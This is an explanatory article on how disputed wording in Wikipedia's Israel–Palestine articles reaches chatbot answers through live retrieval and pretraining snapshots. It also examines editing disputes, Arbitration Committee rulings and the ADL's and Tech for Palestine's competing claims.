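# How Wikipedia's Israel–Palestine articles reach chatbot answers: live retrieval and pretraining compared

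## What retrieval and pretraining are, and why Wikipedia feeds both

Volunteers write and revise Wikipedia in public. Its articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict are among the most bitterly contested on the site, and editors argue over dates, death tolls, and single words in opening sentences. For most of Wikipedia's history, those arguments mattered mainly to people who read the articles. They now also affect people who ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about the conflict, because the chatbots' answers draw partly on Wikipedia text.

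Wikipedia's text can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. On the live route, the chatbot fetches the article, or a recent copy of it, when somebody asks a question. On the training route, the chatbot answers from what its model learned months or years earlier from an older copy. The route affects how quickly disputed wording reaches users and how much someone gains by adding it. Both effects depend partly on how Wikipedia keeps its articles.

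### Revisions and reverts

Every time an editor publishes a change to a Wikipedia article, the software saves a new version, called a revision. Readers see the latest revision, but the earlier ones stay available. Each article has a public list of its revisions, which *Help:Page history* describes as showing the date and time of every edit, who made it, and the editor's short note explaining it. Every old revision also has its own permanent web address, so anyone can check how an article read at a given date and time.

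A revert is an edit that undoes all or part of an earlier edit. Wikipedia's *Help:Reverting* page describes several ways to make one. An editor can "undo" a single edit and keep the later ones. An editor with an extra permission can, with one click, "roll back" the latest run of edits by the last person who edited the page. An editor can also open an old revision and save it again. None of these methods erases anything from the page's history. The most common kind of revert, according to *Research:Revert*, a reference page for people who study editing, is the identity revert, which adds a new revision that exactly matches an earlier one.

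Suppose an editor changes one word in an article's first sentence at 09:10, and a second editor restores the old word at 14:40. The article's chain of revisions is now two longer, and its text is the same as before the first edit. The new word's survival time (the time a wording stays in the article) was five and a half hours. Whether any chatbot user sees that word depends on what copied the page during that time.

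### Pretraining, weights and the data cutoff

The program that writes a chatbot's answers is a language model. Its developer builds it mostly through pretraining, a long first stage in which the model learns to predict text from a very large fixed collection of web pages, books, computer code and encyclopedias. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually comes next, so the penalty is small when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the penalty would be slightly smaller next time. It repeats this across the whole collection.

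Suppose, for example, that the collection completes the phrase "the Israeli … of the West Bank" with "occupation" nine times in ten and with "rule" once in ten, and that nothing else in the context helps predict which word appears. If the model gives "occupation" a probability of *p* and "rule" the remainder, its average penalty is −0.9 log *p* − 0.1 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model towards the mix of wordings in its text. A single article is one contribution to that mix, though repetition can give it more influence than its length would suggest.

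After pretraining, developers refine the model for particular tasks in a stage called "post-training", and improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific report. Post-training also affects tone, including how readily a model's answers take a side on a political question, so the answer a user sees is not a plain average of the pretraining text.

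Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while the model answers. The model's trained-in knowledge, which researchers call parametric knowledge, is what it can tell a user from the weights alone. It stops at the data cutoff, the date after which little or no text entered the training collection. A Wikipedia edit saved the following week can become part of that knowledge only in a later model, or if the developer trains the existing one further.

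### One question answered both ways

Retrieval gets around the training cutoff by fetching text from outside the model when a question comes in and giving it to the model to read. An answer the model writes with retrieved pages in its input is a search-based answer, which the technical literature also calls "grounded" or "retrieval-augmented".

The question "Who is the Pope?" had a new answer by the end of May 2025, because Pope Francis had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. ChatGPT's free version then ran by default on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The model's pretraining text would have named Francis almost everywhere it named a sitting pope, so from its weights alone it would naturally give the outdated answer "Francis" fluently and confidently.

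With retrieval, the model or a separate program first turns the same question into a search query, and a search service returns a list of pages. The chatbot's software copies passages from some of them into the model's input, next to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from both. If one of those passages comes from an up-to-date article on the papacy, the answer should be "Leo XIV". Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the model answers "Francis" again when search is switched off.

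In practice, a single product can combine retrieval and pretraining. Some chatbots search every time. In many others, the model produces either an answer or a search request, and the user may not notice which. Even after a search, the model uses the same weights that it used to choose the query to select what matters from the pages and write the answer. Its trained-in knowledge therefore affects how it interprets what it finds.

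Journalists found what looks like this mixture in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a test that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a common set of 30 news questions, and their journalists graded 2,709 answers. In the examples the EBU printed about the Pope, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis.

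Copilot contradicted itself on 30 May, when it told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that the current pope was Francis, cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on him, and then added that he had died on 21 April 2025. A date less than six weeks old is very unlikely to have come from the model's weights, so the cited article is the most likely source. The claim that Francis was the current pope is what the weights would have supplied. This is an inference, because the EBU graded the answers and not how they were produced, and an outdated sentence in the retrieved text could have caused the same contradiction. Outdated text is a harder explanation to support in another EBU case. Asked by Radio France in May 2025, Gemini treated Donald Trump's re-election as something that might yet happen, although the White House page it cited had the correct information.

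Retrieval can also fail when the model reproduces a page accurately but the page is out of date. In an answer to the BBC, Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006. These systems are more than a year old, and their successors probably make fewer mistakes this crude. But chatbots still usually have the design that allowed these mistakes, in which a model with fixed weights processes text retrieved when the question is asked.

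### Why Wikipedia is on both routes

Developers use Wikipedia for both retrieval and pretraining partly because most of its text carries a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and even sell it if they credit the source and share their version on the same terms. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, also publishes complete copies for download, so developers can get millions of articles in hundreds of languages, in a consistent format, without negotiating with a publisher.

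OpenAI listed English Wikipedia among the five text collections used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and Meta listed Wikipedia among the sources for its first Llama model in 2023. The leading companies now disclose much less about their training text, but they probably still use Wikipedia, since it is free, well edited and was already a standard source.

Search ranking matters most on the live route. Search engines have long placed Wikipedia near the top of the results for the names of people, places and events, so a chatbot that reads only the first few results will often find it. Wikipedia can turn up even when the user asks for something else. The broadcasters in the EBU test began their questions with a request to use their own journalism where possible, but Copilot still cited Dutch Wikipedia in its answer to NOS. The Finnish broadcaster Yle made the same request of ChatGPT, which supported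 a statement about Pope Francis by citing Wikipedia's article about Yle, a page unrelated to the question. These are isolated examples and don't show how often this happens.

In the earlier example, an edit changed a word at 09:10 and was reverted at 14:40. A chatbot that fetches the live page between those times gets the new word, while one that fetches it later gets the old word. A chatbot can also get the new word after the revert if it reads a copy of the page stored during those hours.

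Developers usually train on a snapshot, a copy of Wikipedia as it stood on one date, and the usual kind holds only the latest revision of each article. If the software copies a page before somebody reverts an edit, the new wording enters the snapshot and may leave a trace in every model that a developer trains on it, for as long as people use those models. If the revert comes first, the snapshot won't contain that wording. An editing campaign (an organised effort by several people to move articles in one direction, whether or not it breaks Wikipedia's rules) can therefore affect chatbot answers quickly through live retrieval, but only until somebody reverts its edits. Any effect through training comes later, and reverting the edits after the snapshot is made doesn't remove it.

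### A date, a death toll and a word

How reliable retrieval or pretraining is depends on what Wikipedia's editors are disputing. Wikipedia's article on the three-week war in Gaza that began on 27 December 2008 contains all the relevant kinds of content.

The starting date can be checked. If someone changed it to 28 December, any one of many independent sources would be enough to expose the change, and few editors would defend it. The correct date will appear many times in a model's pretraining data, and a search is likely to return other pages that contradict the altered one. A false date can still get through, but it has little support in either pretraining or retrieval.

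The death toll is contested. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights counted 1,417 Palestinian dead, the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem 1,391, and the Israeli military 1,166. The lowest total is less than a fifth below the highest, but the counts of combatants differ threefold, from 236 (Palestinian Centre) to 350 (B'Tselem) to 709 (Israeli military). Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a combatant, and the Palestinian Centre listed 255 police officers as non-combatants. An editor can therefore bias an article without writing anything false, by choosing whose count goes first or leaving out who did the counting, and a chatbot can do the same by accident when it reduces a paragraph to one number.

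Figures also go out of date, which affects answers from pretraining more than answers from live retrieval. The Gaza Health Ministry, part of the territory's Hamas government, publishes a running count of Palestinians killed in the war that began in October 2023. The United Nations has historically treated the ministry's counts as reliable. The count was 38,443 on 13 July 2024 and 66,288 on 3 October 2025. A model whose training data ended on the earlier date, answering from its weights on the later one, would have understated the count by 27,845 deaths, or 42% of the later figure, even if nobody had tampered with the article and the model had learned it perfectly.

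The last kind is framing, meaning which word the first sentence uses and whether the article asserts it or attributes it to someone. An early version of the article on Israel's West Bank barrier called it a "security fence", and by the end of the same day the text also contained the phrase "apartheid wall". Today, an article on Gaza might state in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel is committing genocide, or it might report who has reached that conclusion and that Israel denies it. Dates and casualty figures can't settle that choice. Framing also doesn't go out of date the way a number does, so a framing in a model's weights can still sound current years later.

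Chatbots can also easily drop the attribution that a Wikipedia article gives for a claim. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini answered that a Wikipedia page described the gesture as part of his appeals to white supremacists. The EBU found that the page had attributed that view to "some media outlets" and cited an article in *Le Monde*.

The EBU's grades show roughly how much harder figures and framings are for chatbots than simple facts. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 47% on how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake, and 40% on whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator. Each percentage is based on about 90 answers, but one question of each kind is weak evidence for a general pattern. The rates for other simple factual questions were somewhat higher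 than for the World Cup question, at 14% for where Musk comes from and 18% for whether Türkiye is in the EU, but still well below those for the earthquake and Orbán questions.

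## How disputed wording enters Israel–Palestine articles and how long it stays

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but editing those on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict requires an account that is at least 30 days old and has at least 500 edits, on any subject. The rule comes from the Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers elected by other editors to handle serious misconduct. The committee has kept special restrictions on the topic since 2008 and has tightened them several times.

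### What the rules stop, and what gets past them

The committee also limits editors to one revert per article in 24 hours on articles about the conflict, compared with three on most of Wikipedia. Administrators, who are volunteers given extra powers by the community, can block editors who break this limit. They can also protect a page so that only accounts above a chosen level, or only administrators, can edit it. Protection ends a dispute by freezing the current text, whichever side wrote it.

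When editors can't agree on a wording, one of them can open a formal discussion called a request for comment, which usually runs for about 30 days. An editor who took no part then reads the arguments and announces what, if anything, the participants agreed on. That editor should weigh the arguments by their sources and Wikipedia's policies rather than just count votes.

The resulting wording can stay in an article for a long time. A sentence near the top of the Zionism article describes early Zionists as wanting a Jewish state with as few Palestinian Arabs as possible. According to *100 האנשים שהפכו את ויקיפדיה לנשק נגד ישראל*, a February 2026 article in the Israeli business daily Globes, a formal discussion accepted the sentence as neutral, and a twelve-month freeze on changing it began in February 2025. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism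 and in support of Israel, said instead that one editor changed the wording and then imposed the freeze, according to Jewish Insider's (2025) summary. If Globes is right, the sentence had much more support than the ADL's account suggests. The freeze has ended, and the core of the wording remains, according to *טבח ה-7 באוקטובר, חמאס ומשפחת ביבס*, an article on the Israeli news site Ynet about the ADL's latest research.

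These rules work well against one-off vandalism. Someone who opens an account to add a false date to the Hamas article can't save the edit, and reaching the threshold in the minimum 30 days takes almost 17 edits a day. Some people still reach it by making hundreds of trivial changes elsewhere. In December 2024 the committee penalised several pro-Palestinian editors for canvassing (recruiting people to sway a discussion) and accused them of encouraging others to game the threshold. It has also described sock puppets, extra accounts that one person runs under other names, as an ongoing problem.

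The rules do much less to restrain a patient editor with thousands of edits, who can still make one revert every day. The ADL traced a long argument over the word "reportedly" in the opening of the article on sexual violence in the October 7 attacks. Ynet reported that one account repeatedly restored the word over 15 months, after at least four other editors had tried to remove it. In March 2024, a UN team had found reasonable grounds to believe that rape and other sexual violence took place at several sites.

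Another account edited the Zionism article 543 times, adding about 193,000 characters and removing about 188,000, so much of the content changed while the length stayed nearly the same. A series like this can consist entirely of edits that follow the rules. Globes suggested that the 500-edit threshold may even protect such changes by keeping out newcomers who would otherwise reverse them.

### The January 2025 ruling

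The Arbitration Committee judges editors' behavior and leaves article content to the editors. On 23 January 2025 it barred eight editors from the topic. The Forward's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* describes six of them as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israel. The accusations included edit warring (repeatedly reverting one another), incivility, non-neutral editing and sock puppets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Cabal editing Wikipedia to add anti-Israel, antisemitic bias*. The committee also banned one pro-Palestinian editor from English Wikipedia and gave one pro-Israel editor a suspended ban.

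The ruling also created a penalty called the balanced editing restriction, which allows an editor to make no more than a third of their edits on the conflict. The committee can impose it on someone who has broken no conduct rule. It targets people who edit little else on Wikipedia, and is probably the closest a conduct rule can come to addressing slow, persistent editing.

The ADL welcomed the action against the six, according to WLS-AM's *Dozens of Wikipedia editors pushed anti-Israel bias* (2025), but other critics of Wikipedia thought it far too weak. In Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court on the Verge of Topic Banning 8 Editors*, a longtime editor who runs a blog about anti-Israel bias on the site called the expected bans "flabby and insufficient" and said the committee had added the two pro-Israel editors only to appear balanced.

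More bans followed in 2026. In January, the committee voted 7–5 to ban Iskandar323, an editor with almost 50,000 edits, for repeatedly breaking an earlier ban from the topic. On 28 April, it voted 12–0 to ban M.Bitton, who had made more than 64,000 edits. Both can appeal after a year, according to the Jewish News Syndicate (JNS) article *Wikipedia banning two anti-Israel editors a ‘significant step,’ expert says*. Administrators can also ban editors without a committee vote. One administrator set another editor's ban from the topic at 90 days, and administrators then made it indefinite, according to JNS's *Wikipedia bans anti-Israel editor from editing articles on Israeli-Palestinian conflict*.

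None of these decisions changed the text of any article. A ban stops a person from editing, but what they wrote stays until another editor changes it.

### "Blockaded"

In the first sentence of the article on the October 7 attacks, the attackers come from "the blockaded Gaza Strip". According to JNS's *First line of Wikipedia Oct. 7 entry*, an editor added "blockaded" in February 2026 and met slight resistance from one other editor on the article's talk page, where editors publicly discuss the article. More editors objected in August. On 11 September, an editor who had defended the word opened a formal discussion.

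The editors disagree less about whether Israel restricted what entered Gaza than about what the word implies in the first line. The editor who opened the discussion called the blockade a defining feature of the subject and said that a reader new to it needs that context. The same editor relied on the historian Rashid Khalidi and compared the wording to noting that the Warsaw Ghetto uprising opposed an oppressive regime. An opponent answered that "the word suggests justification", and that an uninformed reader might think all food and supplies were cut off.

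Critics outside Wikipedia objected more strongly. Alyza Lewin of the Combat Antisemitism Movement told JNS that editors had added "blockaded" to try to justify a massacre. In the opinion column *Three years of lies and slander*, Menken (2026) objected that the article's first sentence leaves out Egypt, which also borders Gaza and also limited what could enter, and that roughly 18,000 Gazans held permits to work in Israel. Those are good reasons to explain the restrictions somewhere in the article, but they don't show that "blockaded" is false, and a reader could accept them all and still disagree with Menken about the first sentence.

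The discussion was still open when JNS published its report on 2 October. About ten days later, around when a 30-day discussion would have ended, Menken quoted the opening sentence with "blockaded" still in it. By then the word had been in place for more than seven months, assuming nobody had temporarily removed it. Neither account reports the outcome of the discussion, so the word may have stayed because editors agreed to keep it or because nobody had yet ruled.

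The ADL also presented the same opening as a case in which an edit was reverted but its framing remained, Ynet reported. One account had rewritten the opening to say that the attackers "broke out" of a blockaded Gaza, and had deleted a reference to the first invasion of Israeli territory since 1948. Another editor reverted those changes within hours, but the ADL found in September that the opening still described Gaza as blockaded. The ADL's explanation is possible, but if the February edit was a separate one, the description was there because an editor had added it independently and nobody had removed it.

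### Jimmy Wales and the "Gaza genocide" article

In July 2024, after two months of debate, editors changed the title of an article on allegations of genocide in Gaza to "Gaza genocide". By the autumn of 2025 its first line described, without attribution, an "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" by Israel. Disputes continued, and on 28 October an editor locked the page.

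On Sunday 2 November Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia and sits on the Wikimedia Foundation's board, wrote on the talk page that the article fell short of the site's "high standards" and needed "immediate attention". Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) at first reported that Wales had locked the page himself, and corrected this two days later. Wales had only posted a comment where other editors post theirs.

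*Wikipedia as Infrastructure for Knowledge Poisoning* (Lir, 2026), a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), summarises Wales's argument that the genocide claim is disputed, that Wikipedia's neutrality policy therefore forbids stating it as fact, and that the article should describe the controversy instead. Lir, who shares Wales's view, described the response from several editors as fierce and hostile. One reply was a formal request to ban Wales from the subject.

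The case for the existing sentence starts from the same policy, under which editors weigh views by the quality of the published sources behind them, so a government's denial doesn't automatically outweigh expert opinion. By November 2025 a UN commission of inquiry and the International Association of Genocide Scholars had both concluded that Israel's conduct in Gaza amounted to genocide. Israel rejected this, and the International Court of Justice had not ruled. The dispute is over whether agreement among many specialists is enough for Wikipedia to assert a legal conclusion that no court has yet reached, which editors can't settle by looking up a fact.

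Wales's objection did not quickly change the wording across the site. Three months later, Globes found that the article on Israel described the country's response to October 7 as genocide against Palestinians in Gaza, with a link to the longer article. While that longer article was locked, a chatbot that fetched it would have received the disputed first line but not Wales's objection, which was on a different page.

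### 17,000 characters from the "Gaza war" article

Removing text can change an article as much as adding it. *Biased Wikipedia edits on Israel, Oct. 7 remain on site* (Stub, 2026), published in the Times of Israel, reports the ADL's account of one large removal. In November 2023, the editor Iskandar323 removed about 17,000 characters of text and citations from the "Gaza war" article. The removed material included forensic accounts of victims whom attackers had bound and burned, evidence relating to sexual violence, and a description of video showing an attempted decapitation. Another 7,400 characters were removed two days later, including testimony from soldiers and from ZAKA, an Israeli volunteer group that recovers bodies.

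The remaining text said that the attackers "reportedly engaged" in such violence. According to Israel National News' *ADL*, which closely follows the ADL's own announcement, nobody has restored the forensic material in the almost three years since its removal.

The public page history shows the size and time of such an edit, but its significance is harder to judge. The "Gaza war" article covers the whole war, while separate articles cover the October 7 attacks and the sexual violence during them, and editors routinely move detail from a long general article into a narrower one. The article on the attacks mentions reports of dozens of rapes and sexual assaults and links to a longer treatment, but the particular forensic accounts may not be in either. Judging the edit fairly would require comparing the deleted passages with those other articles as they stood in November 2023 and considering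 the editor's stated reason.

Moving text to another page can greatly reduce how many people read it. On 10 October 2023, three days after the attacks, an editor moved most of the Hamas article's material on antisemitism, human shields, child combatants and human rights abuses to a separate page, "Criticism of Hamas". Ynet reported that the main article was getting close to a million views a day at the time, and the new page only thousands. A chatbot that retrieves only the main article misses the moved text, but a model trained on a full snapshot of Wikipedia has both pages in its training data.

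### What the ADL counted

The main statistic in the ADL's *Damage Done* (October 2026) also comes from Iskandar323's edits. ADL researchers reviewed the account's edits to six articles: "Israel", "Hamas", "Zionism", "Jews", "Gaza war" and "October 7 attacks". Of the 382 edits they could examine, 346 (91%) remained in August. The ADL concluded that Wikipedia bans editors but leaves the damage in place.

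The first half of that conclusion is right, since the Arbitration Committee doesn't review content. A survival rate alone doesn't establish the second half. An edit can survive because it is right, because it is wrong and nobody noticed, or because it only tidied a footnote. Ynet made this point when it reported the number. Most edits by most experienced editors survive, so the 91% rate is meaningful only when compared with the rate for other experienced editors on the same six articles. The published accounts of the study don't include that comparison. The sample is also small, since its 382 edits are about 1.5% of the more than 25,900 article edits that Lir credits to Iskandar323.

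These pages are also among the most closely watched on the site, and hundreds of qualified editors could have reversed a bad edit. They may have left most edits in place because they found them acceptable, but Lir's interviews with 19 veteran Jewish editors suggest that some had given up. Many described constant opposition and complaints, and some stopped editing sensitive subjects or left Wikipedia. Nineteen interviews can't show how many people gave up, but they are a reason not to assume that editors agreed with the edits they left in place.

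The ADL's other headline figure, a fall of about 95% in coordinated editing, counts only joint talk-page conversations among the roughly 30 editors it had named. It compares the six months before the ADL's first report, in March 2025, with the six months after. Cases in which these editors edited the same article close together fell by 88%, while their total edits fell by only 27%.

The group had shrunk by about a third. A drop from 30 people to 20 cuts the number of possible pairs from 435 to 190, so joint activity would fall by about 56% even if nobody changed their habits. The rest of the decline looks like a real change. But the people who remained were editing around 9% more on average than before. Talk-page conversation is also an odd thing to count as coordination, since Wikipedia tells editors to settle their disagreements there.

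The claim that these editors coordinated comes from the ADL's March 2025 report, *Editing for Hate*. The ADL compared the suspected editors with groups such as the leading editors of the Israel–Hamas war page and a random set of very active editors. It found that the suspects were more than twice as active on average, and it measured how close together in time each group edited, as Jewish Journal's *Anti-Israel Wikipedia Editors Working in Close Coordination* explained. People who edit the same pages twice as much will edit close together in time more often, whether or not they coordinate. The ADL also treated the war-page editors' lower activity as a sign that they were genuine, which comes close to assuming its conclusion.

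The ADL named about 30 editors in the group, Globes cited monitoring organizations that listed about 40, and Lir puts the number at around 100. In her INSS paper, Lir wrote of networks with "centralized structures and rigid institutional discipline", but she had earlier described the same people to Globes as a heterogeneous group with an ideological affinity. Editing patterns alone support the description she gave Globes much better than the one in her paper. She also treats the Zionism articles on two rival encyclopedias, Grokipedia and Justapedia, as examples of balance, which is useful only to readers who already agree with her about what a balanced article would say.

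*Damage Done* then names 19 accounts that, in the ADL's view, still push articles in one direction, including eight from the original group and 11 that its first report had left out. Of 229 articles that at least two of the 19 had edited, 144 had been edited most recently by one of the 11. The ADL called that holding the last word, and Israel National News repeated its claim that the latest edit is effectively the page's current text. That claim is mistaken because the latest revision includes everything earlier editors wrote that nobody removed, and the person who saved it may only have fixed a comma.

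The count of reverts on sexual-violence articles is better evidence, because a revert at least shows someone defending one version of the text. Accounts in the study made 832 of the 9,576 edits (just under 9%) to four such articles and their talk pages, and reverted other people at least 89 times.

### What Tech for Palestine documented, and what it stands accused of

Tech for Palestine, a coalition of pro-Palestinian technology workers, answered the ADL in November 2026 with *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia*. It lists 17 pro-Israel efforts to manipulate the site since 2001 and describes nine as still active.

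Wikipedia's decisions support part of this list. In 2008, leaked emails appeared to show the pro-Israel group CAMERA recruiting editors who would pretend to be interested in other subjects, become administrators, and then use their powers against pro-Palestinian editors. At least five people received lifetime bans. In 2013, an employee of the group NGO Monitor lost the right to edit on the conflict after concealing where he worked and misusing a second account. In early 2024, the Arbitration Committee banned three editors over a pro-Israel campaign in which a banned person directed others' edits after October 7.

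Tech for Palestine also counts items such as a 2010 course in which two Israeli right-wing groups openly taught people how to edit from a Zionist point of view. The course was an editing campaign, but teaching people to edit isn't in itself misconduct, so the total of 17 doesn't mean 17 proven cases of cheating. Tech for Palestine's page also gives $729 million as Israel's propaganda budget for 2026 and $98 million as money from pro-Israel political committees to 26 US politicians, but neither figure is spending on Wikipedia.

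Lir and Tech for Palestine describe largely the same political pressure on Wikipedia, but Lir sees it as recognition of a problem, while Tech for Palestine sees it as intimidation. Lir lists a letter from Senator Ted Cruz, a warning from the US attorney in Washington about the Wikimedia Foundation's tax exemption, and a House investigation into coordinated editing. Tech for Palestine quotes the ADL naming this scrutiny among the sources of pressure on the site. Tech for Palestine also says that some editors received death threats after opponents published their identities, and that the ADL's chief executive has spoken of 45 full-time analysts "tracking" editors.

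Tech for Palestine overstated its case when it announced that no claim in the ADL's two reports survived its check, since *Damage Done* correctly reports that several of the editors it criticises were banned. The narrower charge that the ADL never shows a false fact in an article is stronger, as most of the ADL's examples concern removal, emphasis and hedging. *Inside the ADL's Onslaught on Wikipedia* (Macleod, 2026), a sympathetic account of Tech for Palestine's work, quotes the historian Shira Klein making a similar complaint about the 2025 report. Klein, whose research the ADL had used, asked for evidence that editors had misrepresented peer-reviewed literature.

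The article on Shiri Bibas and her two small sons, whose bodies Hamas returned in February 2025, comes closest to an exception. An editor removed the statement that their captors had murdered them and wrote that neither Israel nor Hamas had presented evidence. Israeli forensic authorities had determined, as Ynet noted, that the three were murdered, and had found nothing to support Hamas's claim that an airstrike killed them. The editor's sentence was false if an official finding counts as presenting evidence. Even if it doesn't, the sentence would have left readers without information that was publicly available.

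Tech for Palestine has itself been accused of team editing and canvassing. The accusation comes from the person who compiled a 244-page dossier of screenshots from the group's channel on Discord, a chat service, covering 6 February to 3 September 2024. Jewish Journal's *Gaming the Wiki System* drew on the dossier, and an editor quoted by the newspaper said that at least 12 people had knowingly broken the rules. The group replies that the ADL's data contain only 260 edits over eight months, none of them to the core articles on the conflict. It says that an experienced editor makes more edits than that in a day, and that an editing campaign the ADL itself ran in 2021 made 261.

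Comparing 260 edits to a day's work is an exaggeration. By Lir's figures, Iskandar323 averaged about six article edits a day, so that account would have needed about six weeks to make 260. Still, 260 is a small number for a group accused of a systematic campaign, though the investigators called it a conservative estimate. A low edit count also doesn't rule out the alleged canvassing, because a dozen people who turn up together in one formal discussion can, without editing the article, help settle a sentence that then stands for a year.

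Page histories can't settle that part of the argument. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper about Wikipedia produced by its editors, pointed out in response to an earlier report by Lir that Wikipedia logs administrators' actions as publicly as edits. But the logs don't show why people acted, or what they had said to one another on Discord or by email.

### Survival time

The logs show how long a wording lasted, whatever its author intended. Changes in this topic lasted from a few hours to almost three years.

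| Change | Entered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers "broke out" of Gaza ("October 7 attacks") | date not reported | hours, then a revert (Ynet) |
| "Blockaded" in the first sentence of the same article | February 2026 | more than 7 months, still there in mid-October (JNS, Menken) |
| "As few Palestinian Arabs as possible" ("Zionism") | by February 2025 | at least 19 months, core wording still there in October 2026 (Globes, Ynet) |
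| Removal of about 17,000 characters ("Gaza war") | November 2023 | almost 3 years, still not restored in October 2026 (Stub, Israel National News) |

Three of the four durations are minimums, because the change was still in place when somebody last reported on it. Journalists and campaigners also picked these cases because the edits had lasted or had caused a row, so they don't show how long a disputed edit typically survives. The typical time is probably much shorter.

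When editors keep removing and restoring a word, such as "reportedly", its chance of being in a developer's copy of Wikipedia depends on the total time it spent in the article. Suppose a developer copies Wikipedia once every 30 days, at a time unrelated to the dispute. A word present for a total of *T* days during that period has a *T*/30 chance of being in the copy. The word in the earlier example, which lasted five and a half hours, has a chance of about 1 in 130. A word that stays for seven months without a break will be in every copy made during those months.

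With live retrieval, each question is a separate chance to pick up disputed wording, so the wording's reach depends on how many people ask while it is up as well as how long it stays. Wording that spent an hour in the Hamas article in October 2023, when the article drew close to a million views a day, reached far more readers than it would have in an hour of a quiet month, and the same probably holds for questions to a chatbot. Developers copy Wikipedia for training on their own schedule, so a surge of public interest doesn't make a snapshot more likely to catch a short-lived edit.

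Wording can also remain online after Wikipedia editors remove it, because other websites copy it. The Washington Times' *October 7 2023*, a page that collects the newspaper's coverage, includes an older version of the Wikipedia article's opening, credited to Wikipedia, that contains the word "blockaded". Wikipedia editors have since rearranged the sentence with that word. If they also drop the word, it will stay on the newspaper's page until someone there updates the text, and a chatbot's search could still find it.

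## From a saved edit to a search-based answer: the steps and the delays

When an editor added "blockaded" to the first sentence of the October 7 article in February 2026, the new wording was public as soon as Wikipedia's software saved the revision. It could appear in a search-based answer only after a system outside Wikipedia had copied the page. The chatbot then had to run a search, find that copy, select the sentence, and keep the word when it wrote its answer. A word can be lost at any of these steps, and several add a delay.

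### How a new revision leaves Wikipedia

Wikipedia itself causes very little of the delay. Its servers store ready-made pages for readers who aren't logged in, but the software discards the stored page when somebody edits the article, so readers normally get the new version within seconds.

Much of the later delay comes from search indexes, which are search engines' stored copies of the web, arranged so that software can look up pages by their words. A program called a crawler fills the index by visiting pages and copying their text, so a search relies on the old text until the crawler returns. Crawlers generally return sooner to pages that change often or attract many readers. The October 7 article may wait only minutes or hours, while an article on a small West Bank village may wait days or weeks.

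A chatbot company can also keep a cache, which holds copies of pages its software has already fetched. In 2025, Google told developers that a Gemini tool looked for a web page among Google's stored copies first and fetched the live page only if it found none. In its instructions for a similar tool in Claude, Anthropic warned that the text might not be the latest version. Caches save time and money, and for most pages a few hours' delay is harmless. During an edit war, however, the age of the stored copy can determine which side's wording the user reads.

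Fetching the live page avoids this delay for both edits and reverts. However, the fetch can fail because many websites limit automated visits. The chatbot may then have only the short extracts in the search results, which can come from an older version of the page.

### What Wikimedia Enterprise sells, and who buys it

Companies that use Wikipedia's text in bulk can also get it directly from the Wikimedia Foundation through its commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise. Its three products deliver the same data in different ways. Realtime sends customers every change as it happens, including deletions, or bundles the changes into a file every hour. On-demand returns a single article when the customer requests it by name. Snapshot supplies the whole of one language's Wikipedia as a compressed file.

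Only paying customers can use Realtime, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Getting Started* guide. A free account still allows up to 50,000 On-demand requests a month, each of which returns the current version of an article, so a small developer can get the latest wording of a disputed article for free.

On 15 January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise (2026) published a list of its partners. It named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity for the first time, alongside Google and five smaller organisations: Ecosia, Nomic, Pleias, ProRata and Reef Media. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't on the list, but they can still get Wikipedia's text through search engines, their own crawlers or the free services, and either company may have signed a contract since.

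Wikimedia didn't specify which product each company uses, or which of the company's services use it. Microsoft's place on the list therefore doesn't show that Copilot's answers draw on the live stream. A company could instead use snapshots to train a model, or On-demand to fill in facts on a search page.

Wikimedia's descriptions also differ on how often the snapshots are updated. The January announcement described hourly updates. According to the product page, free accounts get a new snapshot every month and paying accounts get one every day. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What APIs are available with Enterprise* also describes the snapshots as daily. Daily is probably right for paying customers, since two of the three descriptions give that frequency.

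The choice of product matters most after someone vandalises an article. Wikimedia Enterprise tells customers in its help page *Some of the content that came through the Realtime feed was vandalized* that bad revisions last for widely varying times, depending on the language and its community of editors. When volunteers repair the article, Realtime customers automatically receive the repaired text as a new revision. Other customers have to request the page again and replace their copy, which they will do only if they know something is wrong or refresh on a schedule.

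For this reason, Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are the advantages of using the Realtime API* recommends the stream for products that follow current events or are at risk from vandalism. The stream also delivers vandalism sooner, but customers can reduce that risk by holding back revisions that Wikimedia's software scores as likely to be reverted, as Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* explains.

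### Whether the chatbot searches, and for what

Even a fresh copy of an article has no effect on an answer if the chatbot doesn't search. Chatbots usually search when asked about this week's events, but they may not when asked "In what year did Hamas win the Palestinian elections?", because the model can produce a plausible answer from its weights. Many questions about the history of the conflict are like this, so many people who ask about the subject of a historical article may get answers that don't reflect a new edit to it. Users can often turn search on themselves, but most probably leave the default setting.

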